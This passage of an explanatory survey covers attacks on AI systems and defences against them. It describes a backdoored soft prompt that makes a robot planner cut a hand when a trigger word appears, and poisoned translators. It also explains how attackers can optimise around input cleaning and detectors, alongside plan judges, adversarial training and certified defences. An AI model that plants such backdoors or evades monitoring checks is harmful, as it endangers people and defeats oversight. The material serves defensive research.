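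The robot's maker uses a general language model on a central server and doesn't change its parameters. To adapt the model to household tasks, the maker tunes a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that the software places before the user's words. A soft prompt works like written instructions, but training sets the vectors' values directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words. In the experiments, the soft prompt was 64 tokens long. The attacker plants the backdoor in the soft prompt and leaves the language model unchanged.

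Write P for the soft prompt, x for a task, y for the correct plan, τ for the trigger word and y* for the attacker's plan. The attacker looks for a soft prompt that does two things at once:

minimise L(P, x, y) + L(P, x + τ, y*) over P

The first term keeps the normal plans good. The second makes the model write the harmful plan whenever the trigger follows the task. In most tests the harmful plan had three steps: find a knife, grab it and cut a hand.

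The method supports several triggers, so the attacker can switch to another if someone notices the first. When the researchers chose ten trigger words arbitrarily, an unrelated word in the same position set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time, presumably because the model had learned to react to any odd word at the end. To fix this, they added a step before the main training to learn which tokens make good triggers. This cut accidental activation to 2.5% and raised the success rate of the least reliable trigger from 86.7% to 97.5%.

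### Success rates and the toy hand

With two triggers, the attack scored between 97.3% and 100% on seven openly available models, from GPT-2 Large to models with 8 billion parameters. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of the plans were free of the harmful steps, by the paper's measure. A version with two different harmful plans, one for each trigger, scored 99.1% on both.

The success score gives equal credit for each of the attacker's steps. A plan that finds and grabs a knife but cuts an apple would score two-thirds, although it harms nobody. This matters little because the scores are so high. Even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

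The backdoor also didn't make the planner noticeably worse at its job. The researchers ran normal plans for six tasks in a household simulator, and all five models had average success rates two to seven percentage points higher with the backdoored soft prompt than with a clean one. Results for individual tasks varied much more. With Llama 2, success at working on a computer fell from 96.9% to 61.5%, while success at watching television rose from 4.7% to 50.8%. Even the clean planners completed only 37% to 69% of tasks, so a user would have trouble recognising a backdoor from occasional bad plans.

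The physical demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on a table. The researchers told the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger "herical". The robot put the apple on a cutting board and picked up the knife, as it might for a harmless request, but the last step was to cut the hand. Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* and Popular Science give the trigger as "CF", but in the paper "cf" is an example of the arbitrary triggers used in earlier research.

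*Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the project's video page, shows one harmful run on the real robot and one normal run. The runs show that a physical robot can carry out a plan from the compromised model, but they don't give a success rate. The toy hand lay still on the table among the other objects, whereas a person would move. The demonstration also didn't test the force limits or contact sensors that many robots working near people have. Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that the demonstration shows the threat "can be fatal", which goes further than the evidence.

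The attack also needs software that lets the robot apply "cut" to "hand". A list of permitted objects for each action would block this plan, but not one made entirely of permitted actions, such as putting a box of medicine in the bin.

### Checking the plan before the robot moves

In *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a second, trusted language model judges the plan. This requires no knowledge of the trigger, or even of whether there is a backdoor, because the second model checks only what the robot is about to do.

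PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects that the plan involves. The judge then considers one step at a time, along with the steps before it and the current state of the objects. If it finds the step harmless, another call to a language model updates the record of the objects' state, for instance by noting that a glass now contains detergent. This record is meant to help the judge catch harm that builds up over several steps, such as pouring that glass into a coffee maker, which would be normal if it didn't contain detergent.

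To test the method, the researchers started with 750 harmless household plans and inserted 91 kinds of harmful behaviour to create malicious versions. In the hardest versions, at least five ordinary steps separated the harmful ones. For comparison, they had each judge read the whole plan at once, with the full description of the room. Recall is the share of malicious plans the judge caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

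| Judge | Whole plan, recall | Whole plan, precision | PROTEA, recall | PROTEA, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these three judges, checking step by step did not catch more attacks overall, and it caused many more false alarms. The judges flagged walking towards a bin as suspicious before the robot had thrown anything away, and they flagged wasteful actions, such as discarding clean towels, as harmful.

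PROTEA helped weaker judges. When given whole plans, Llama 3.3 70B caught 78.7% of the malicious ones, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%, and all three missed more when the harmful steps were further apart. Removing irrelevant objects raised their recall by up to about 30% on the harder plans, and the full step-by-step method worked best. Altaweel and colleagues recommend either PROTEA or the whole-plan check for stronger judges, but their results favour the whole-plan check. It also takes less computation, because PROTEA makes two calls to a language model for almost every step.

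The paper doesn't give a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless plans that the judge stops. Readers can't calculate this rate from precision without knowing how many test plans were harmless and how many were malicious. If the test had equal numbers of each, Grok-3-mini would have stopped about 7% of harmless plans when it read whole plans and 43% with PROTEA. Attacks should be far rarer in real use than in the test. In a home where one plan in 1,000 is malicious, a 7% rate means roughly 70 false alarms for every attack, and people may start to override the check.

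The researchers also don't report running PROTEA on plans from MuTRAP. The harmful behaviours in their test include fires, electrical hazards, poisoning, harm to animals, damage to property and the loss of important items such as keys and phones, but not cutting a person. A judge would probably recognise "cut hand" easily, but an attacker who expects a judge would choose something less obvious, and the judges were worst at noticing lost items. On the real robot, the researchers showed a malicious plan running to the end, with the medicine in the bin, but didn't show PROTEA stopping it.

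### What each attacker must control

Someone attacking the translator needs to control only some web pages. They don't need to know which companies will use the pages or how their models work, and one set of pages could affect several translators. But they can't be sure that the poison will reach the training data or outweigh the correct pairs, and they can't choose when it takes effect. The trigger is an ordinary phrase, so innocent users set off the attack whenever they translate it.

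Attacking the robot requires much more access to the product. The attacker has to tune the soft prompt or supply the data for it, and the published method also uses the language model's parameters to choose the triggers. Gadget quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, as saying that the attacker needs only knowledge of the application and the model's architecture. That understates the access used in the experiments, where the attacker had the model's parameters and all the training data. The experiments included no closed commercial models. Rakin argues more persuasively that robotics companies often rely on outside firms for training, and such a firm would have this access.

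The attacker must also get the trigger into the robot's instructions once it is in service, either by speaking to the robot or by altering its commands. A meaningless word is unlikely to come up by accident, so the attacker can choose when to set off the backdoor. A visible trigger does not have to be in the instructions. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a CD as the trigger for a backdoored robot arm. When the CD was in view and the robot was told to put rubbish in the bin, it tried to put the bin in the rubbish.

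## Defences and what each can guarantee

Most of the defences described so far address one kind of attack, and researchers tested many of them only against attackers who didn't know about them. A defence that passes such a test may still fail later. A proof can give stronger assurance, but only for the changes and outputs it covers. Safeguards outside the model can limit the harm a wrong output does.

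### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry and colleagues express the aim of adversarial training in one formula:

minimise E[max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S] over θ

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the first section, and E averages the result over the training examples. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, but on the attacked inputs.

In one training step, the software takes N examples and keeps the parameters fixed while it runs an attack such as PGD on each, which gives the perturbations δ₁*, …, δ_N*. It then keeps the perturbations fixed and updates the parameters. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the update as

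θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ*, yᵢ)

where η is the step size. The next step attacks the updated model, so the perturbations always target its current weaknesses.

A model with two weights illustrates the effect of training on attacked pictures. It scores a picture as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and labels it "cat" if the score is positive. Suppose the weights are 1 and 5, a picture of a cat has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, and an attacker can change each input by 0.2. The attacker can lower the inputs to 0.8 and −0.1, which cuts the score from 1.5 to 0.3. When the picture shows a cat, a training step adds to each weight an amount proportional to its input. Training on the clean picture would raise both weights, but training on the attacked picture raises w₁ and lowers w₂, so the model gradually stops relying on x₂, whose sign the attacker can reverse.

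Keeping the perturbation fixed during the update is a simplification, because the worst perturbation changes with the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

### What adversarial training costs

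On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for each training step. Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training took roughly eight times the usual computation.

The network's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3%. With perturbations of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, it got 56.1% right under a one-step attack, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, which caused errors that the seven-step attack had not.

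Versions of adversarial training that use less computation can fail completely. Digit classifiers trained with large one-step perturbations learned to handle those but had no resistance to PGD, a multi-step attack. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label. A larger one reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested.

The protection depends on the set S. The digit network was trained with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy fell sharply when perturbations were slightly larger. It remained considerably resistant to attacks that limited the total change instead of the change per pixel. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites later work in which PGD training protected mainly against the types of attack used in training, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained on faint noise to withstand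 a sticker.

Robots face the same trade-off. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) reports that faint PGD noise cuts OpenVLA's success rate in simulation from 95% to under 5%. Adversarial fine-tuning of VLAs typically restores 10% to 50% of the lost robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 5% to 15%. A model that had fallen from 95% to 5% would therefore recover to between 14% and 50%. The paper also derives a theoretical limit on having both capability and robustness, but the limit is too loose to predict how well current models can do.

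Training on more kinds of change helps somewhat. Guo, Wu and colleagues designed a method that covers changes to both inputs and movements. It automatically looks for the most harmful type of input change and trains the model to act consistently despite it. *RobustVLA* (2025) reports that this raised the success rate by 12.6 percentage points on π0 and 10.4 on OpenVLA, averaged over 17 kinds of disturbance. These gains are useful, but they don't show how the robots would cope with other kinds of disturbance.

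Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) report in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that most defences for language models also use adversarial training. For translation, this training works only if the altered sentence still matches its translation, so misspellings made better training material than arbitrary word substitutions.

### A radius within which the label can't change

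A certified defence comes with a proof that no allowed perturbation can change the model's output on a given input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for a method that works with any image classifier. The method adds different random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

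Let σ be the noise level, meaning the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, and let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label. If p is above one half, no perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is

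R = 0.25 × 2.33 ≈ 0.58

Cohen and colleagues proved this by considering the worst classifier that could have produced the same probability p. For that classifier, a perturbation of size r lowers the probability of the top label to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a perturbation of 0.25 lowers it from 99% to about 91%, one of 0.5 to about 63%, and one of 0.58 to 50%, where another label could win. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about the classifier.

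The radius limits the total change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Within a radius of 0.58, an attacker can change one value by 148 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by about 5 each. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an attacker who changes them all equally can change each by less than half a level. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph changed each value by up to 0.007. On an image of this size, the total change could reach 2.7, nearly five times the certified radius.

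More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to classify. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the method labels correctly and can also certify at the stated radius. These are the results on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes:

| Noise level σ | Accuracy without an attack | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
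| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

The software can only estimate p, the probability that a noisy copy of an image gets the most common label. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. They used a cautious lower estimate of p, so each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8 times the noise level.

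Predicting a label without a certificate takes only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but this version declines to answer when the vote is too close. An attacker can therefore make the system refuse to answer by using a perturbation that brings two labels close to a tie, which is a problem if a car needs an answer.

### Covering every place a patch could be

A printed patch can completely change the part of the image it covers, so the change usually exceeds any such radius. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead relies on the patch covering only a small area, which means the software can remove it by blacking out the right part of the image.

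The patch could be anywhere in the image, so the software uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one covers the whole patch. Each mask has to be at least as wide as the patch plus the distance between the starting positions of neighbouring masks, minus one pixel. In a row of six pixels, for example, masks three pixels wide starting at positions 0, 2 and 3 are enough for a patch two pixels wide.

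The classifier labels the image once with each mask applied. If all the labels agree, the software returns that label. If they don't, it takes each masked image whose label differs from the majority and applies every mask again on top of the first. If one of these images keeps its label under every second mask, the software returns that label. If this happens for none of them, it returns the majority label.

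The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. Suppose it does, and an attacker adds a patch:

- At least one mask in the first round hides the patch and produces the correct label, so the labels can't all agree on a wrong one.
- A wrong minority label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and brings back the correct label.
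- If the majority label is wrong, the mask that hides the patch produces a correct minority label. Every second mask then leaves an image with no trace of the patch, so this label passes.

The software therefore returns the correct label whatever the patch looks like, even if the attacker knows the model and the defence.

On ImageNet, the method classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. The other 22% or so that it classified correctly have no such guarantee, although an attack on them might still fail. Earlier certified methods classified at most about 55% of clean images correctly.

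Checking the condition requires knowing the correct label. Xiang and colleagues can therefore calculate what share of a labelled test set is certified, but a car's software can't check whether the guarantee applies to the street ahead. The guarantee also covers only patches up to a maximum size that the defender has to assume, and a sticker can exceed that size as the car approaches. A sticker that covers 2% of a camera image at 20 metres covers about 8% at 10 metres.

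### From a label to a movement or a sentence

These proofs rely on labels that either match or don't. A robot's movements rarely match exactly, because covering part of the picture may shift the hand by a harmless millimetre. Each movement also changes what the camera sees next, so a guarantee for one picture doesn't extend to the whole task.

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the masking method to robots by replacing exact agreement with a tolerance. The software hides one part of the image, records the model's planned movement, then adds a second mask, trying each one in turn. It certifies the movement only if none of the second masks changes it by more than the tolerance. One of those masks must hide the patch, so the certified movement is close to one the model would have chosen without seeing the patch. The software certifies a run only if every decision in it passes.

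To set the tolerance, the researchers measured how much each pair of masks changes the movement when there is no attack. They then chose a tolerance that may leave up to half of clean runs uncertified. A looser tolerance would certify more runs but allow the movements to differ more.

In simulated patch attacks, the defended OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA, succeeded in 94% of runs, all of them certified. π0 succeeded in 83.5% of runs, and 61.75% of runs were both successful and certified. On a real arm running π0.5, nine of ten attempts succeeded without a patch and four of ten with one. With the defence, six of ten succeeded despite the patch, and three of those six were certified. With only ten attempts, the improvement could easily be chance.

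A certified movement can still be wrong. The proof compares it with what the model would do with parts of its view blacked out, and if the cup is hidden, the model may, with high confidence, output a movement that misses it. Lu and colleagues guarantee success at the task only if every run within the tolerance succeeds, and nobody can test every such run. The defence also needs a lot of computation. With 64 masks, one decision may require running the model on up to 4,096 mask pairs, although the software stops checking a candidate as soon as it fails.

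*CluCERT* (2025) describes a certificate for text classifiers that guarantees the label stays the same if an attacker changes up to d tokens. Taken literally, this covers changing "good" to "bad" in a review, which should change the label. A translation should also change when the meaning of its source does, so a proof that the output stays the same could guarantee a mistranslation.

A translation is also a long series of choices. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, point out that an ordinary certificate for one token holds only if all the earlier tokens stay the same. If an attacker changes the second token, the certificate for the tenth no longer applies. They distinguish stability, where no token can change, from validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. Validity suits translation better,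 since most sentences have several good translations.

One method protects against poisoned training data by splitting the data into many parts, training a model on each and having the models vote on every token. One poisoned example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models give the leading token 70 votes, another token 20 and the attacker's token 10. Changing 24 votes can't change the winner. To make their own token win, the attacker has to change at least 30.

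Ghitu and Wicker certified some outputs of more than 20 tokens against nine changed training examples, and other systems against changes to 0.5% of the data. In practical backdoor tests, splitting the data and voting reduced attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. But running many models for every token is slow, and the study didn't test translation. Nine examples is also fewer than the 16 used to plant a mistranslation of "help refugees" in a small translator. The proof doesn't cover altered inputs, and no published certificate appears to cover a whole translation of an altered sentence.

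### Cleaning and detecting inputs

Compression, blurring, spelling correction and noise removal all try to destroy a perturbation before it reaches the model. They are cheap and can protect a model that its user can't retrain. Their weakness is that the attacker can include the cleaning step in the search. If c is the cleaning step, the attacker looks for

maximise L(θ, c(x + δ), y) over δ in S

The designers of stop-sign stickers did the same thing for changes in distance and lighting.

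Some cleaning steps, such as rounding each pixel to the nearest of a few levels, have a gradient of zero almost everywhere. This can make a gradient attack fail even though the model is still vulnerable. The attacker can get around this by running the real rounding step but calculating the gradient as if the rounding had not happened, or by using a search that needs no gradient.

A detector has the same weakness. If D gives an input a suspicion score, the attacker can search for

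maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ) over δ in S

where λ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. The detector may still help, because an input that both fools the model and looks innocent is harder to find.

The earlier cases follow this pattern. For example, JPEG compression became less effective against one robot-arm attack once the attack's designers planned for it.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

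*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that an attacker designs after the defence is complete, knowing how it works and limited only by the threat model. The paper argues that every proposal for a defence should include an attempt at such an attack. If the designers then change the defence, they need a new attack.

The attacker's knowledge matters because a deployed defence doesn't stay secret forever. Testing a defence only against older attacks measures how well it resists attacks that weren't designed for it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) considers a test against an attacker unaware of the defence interesting only as a sanity check. If an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind, does no better than the unaware one, the paper treats this as a warning sign that the researchers designed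 the adaptive attack badly.

Reporting a model's accuracy against each attack separately can hide a weakness. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on half the images, but on different halves. The model scores 50% against either attack, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image always succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the attack that works best on it.

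The same argument applies to prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* says that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt to the defence, and describes experiments in which Google included the defence in the attacker's search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts that make a model break its safety rules).

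Even a good adaptive test shows only that skilled people failed to break the defence with a certain amount of effort, not that it cannot be broken. Their failure is useful evidence if they had a real incentive to succeed, but designers have less incentive to break their own defence.

### Safeguards outside the model

Another defence is to assume that someone will eventually fool the model and to limit the damage that can follow. A simple controller can limit a robot arm's speed whatever commands the model sends. The energy of a moving object rises with the square of its speed, so an arm with four kilograms of moving mass carries 2 joules at one metre per second and 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. A limit on force can stop the arm when it pushes against something unexpected. These limits work only if the controller doesn't rely on the model's reading of the scene. They don't prevent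 slow and gentle harm, such as putting medicine in the bin, and even a slow arm can injure someone if it holds a knife.

Comparing sensors makes some attacks harder, since a sticker that fools a camera has no effect on radar. But the designer has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can fool each of two sensors 10% of the time, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, the attacker can hide a real obstacle only 1% of the time but can cause a false stop 19% of the time. If the car brakes only when both report one, the two figures swap. Comparison also doesn't help with information that only one of the sensors can detect, such as the speed limit on a sign, which a camera can read but radar can't.

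Human confirmation suits actions that are rare and hard to undo. People who see constant requests may stop reading them. Nobody can approve every small movement a robot arm makes, but a person could approve its plan. The person must also be able to recognise a problem, and someone who relies on a translation because they can't read the original has no way to judge it.

To separate instructions from data, a system has to do more than label the text in a prompt. In one design, a model that can't control the robot reads each sign and returns only an entry from a short list, such as "stop", "speed limit 50" or "no sign". Other software then decides how the robot responds. A placard could still cause a false entry, but it couldn't be used to pass the robot an instruction that isn't on the list. This restriction is less useful for translation because the output has to be free text.

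Google described a combination of such measures in a blog post in June 2025. According to the company, it trained Gemini 2.5 on adversarial data and added five layers of protection against prompt injection:

- Classifiers look for malicious instructions in emails and files.
- Extra text around the content reminds the model to follow the user's request and ignore other instructions.
- Software blocks external images and removes suspicious links from the output.
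- Gemini asks the user to confirm certain risky actions, such as deleting calendar events.
- Users receive a notice when the system has stopped an attack.

Google says in its post that the layers make attacks more difficult and expensive, but it gives no success rates for attacks with and without them. The post covers the Gemini app and Gemini in Google's office software, not Google Translate, which followed injected instructions eight months after the post. Some of the layers would not have helped Translate, because they protect against actions it cannot take, such as deleting calendar events.

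Layered defences are most useful when they fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their failures are independent, but the second adds nothing if both miss the same 10%. An adaptive attacker will look for inputs that both miss. Asking for confirmation before an action complements a text filter better than a second text filter does, because wording that gets past the filter doesn't also approve the action.

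| Defence | Failure addressed | Kind of evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Misreading inputs altered in ways used in training | Experiments | Weak against other kinds of change; often lowers clean accuracy |
| Randomised smoothing | A small total change that alters an image's label | Proof, with a small chance of error | Tiny radius; slow to certify |
| Double masking | A patch that alters an image's label | Proof, for images that meet its condition | Needs an assumed patch size; can't confirm the condition on new images |
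| Masking with a tolerance, for robots | A patch that alters movements | Proof of consistent movement; ten trials on a real arm | Consistent movements may still fail at the task |
| Voting by models trained on separate data | Poisoned training examples | Proof and experiments | Slow; not tested on translation; doesn't cover altered inputs |
| Input cleaning | Perturbations that depend on fine detail or spelling | Experiments, often with unaware attackers | The attacker can plan for the cleaning step |
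| Detection | Inputs or plans that look suspicious | Experiments | False alarms; attacks designed to look ordinary |
| Comparing sensors | An attack on one type of sensor | Reasoning from the design | Needs a rule for disagreements; some facts are visible to only one sensor |
| Force and speed limits | Injury from a wrong movement | Physics; needs tests on each robot | Slow or gentle harm; dangerous tools |
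| Human confirmation | Risky actions that the user didn't intend | Google's account describes its use but gives no results | Habitual approval; users who can't judge the output |
| Separating instructions from data | Obeying text from strangers | Reasoning from the design | False information still gets through; hard to apply to free text |
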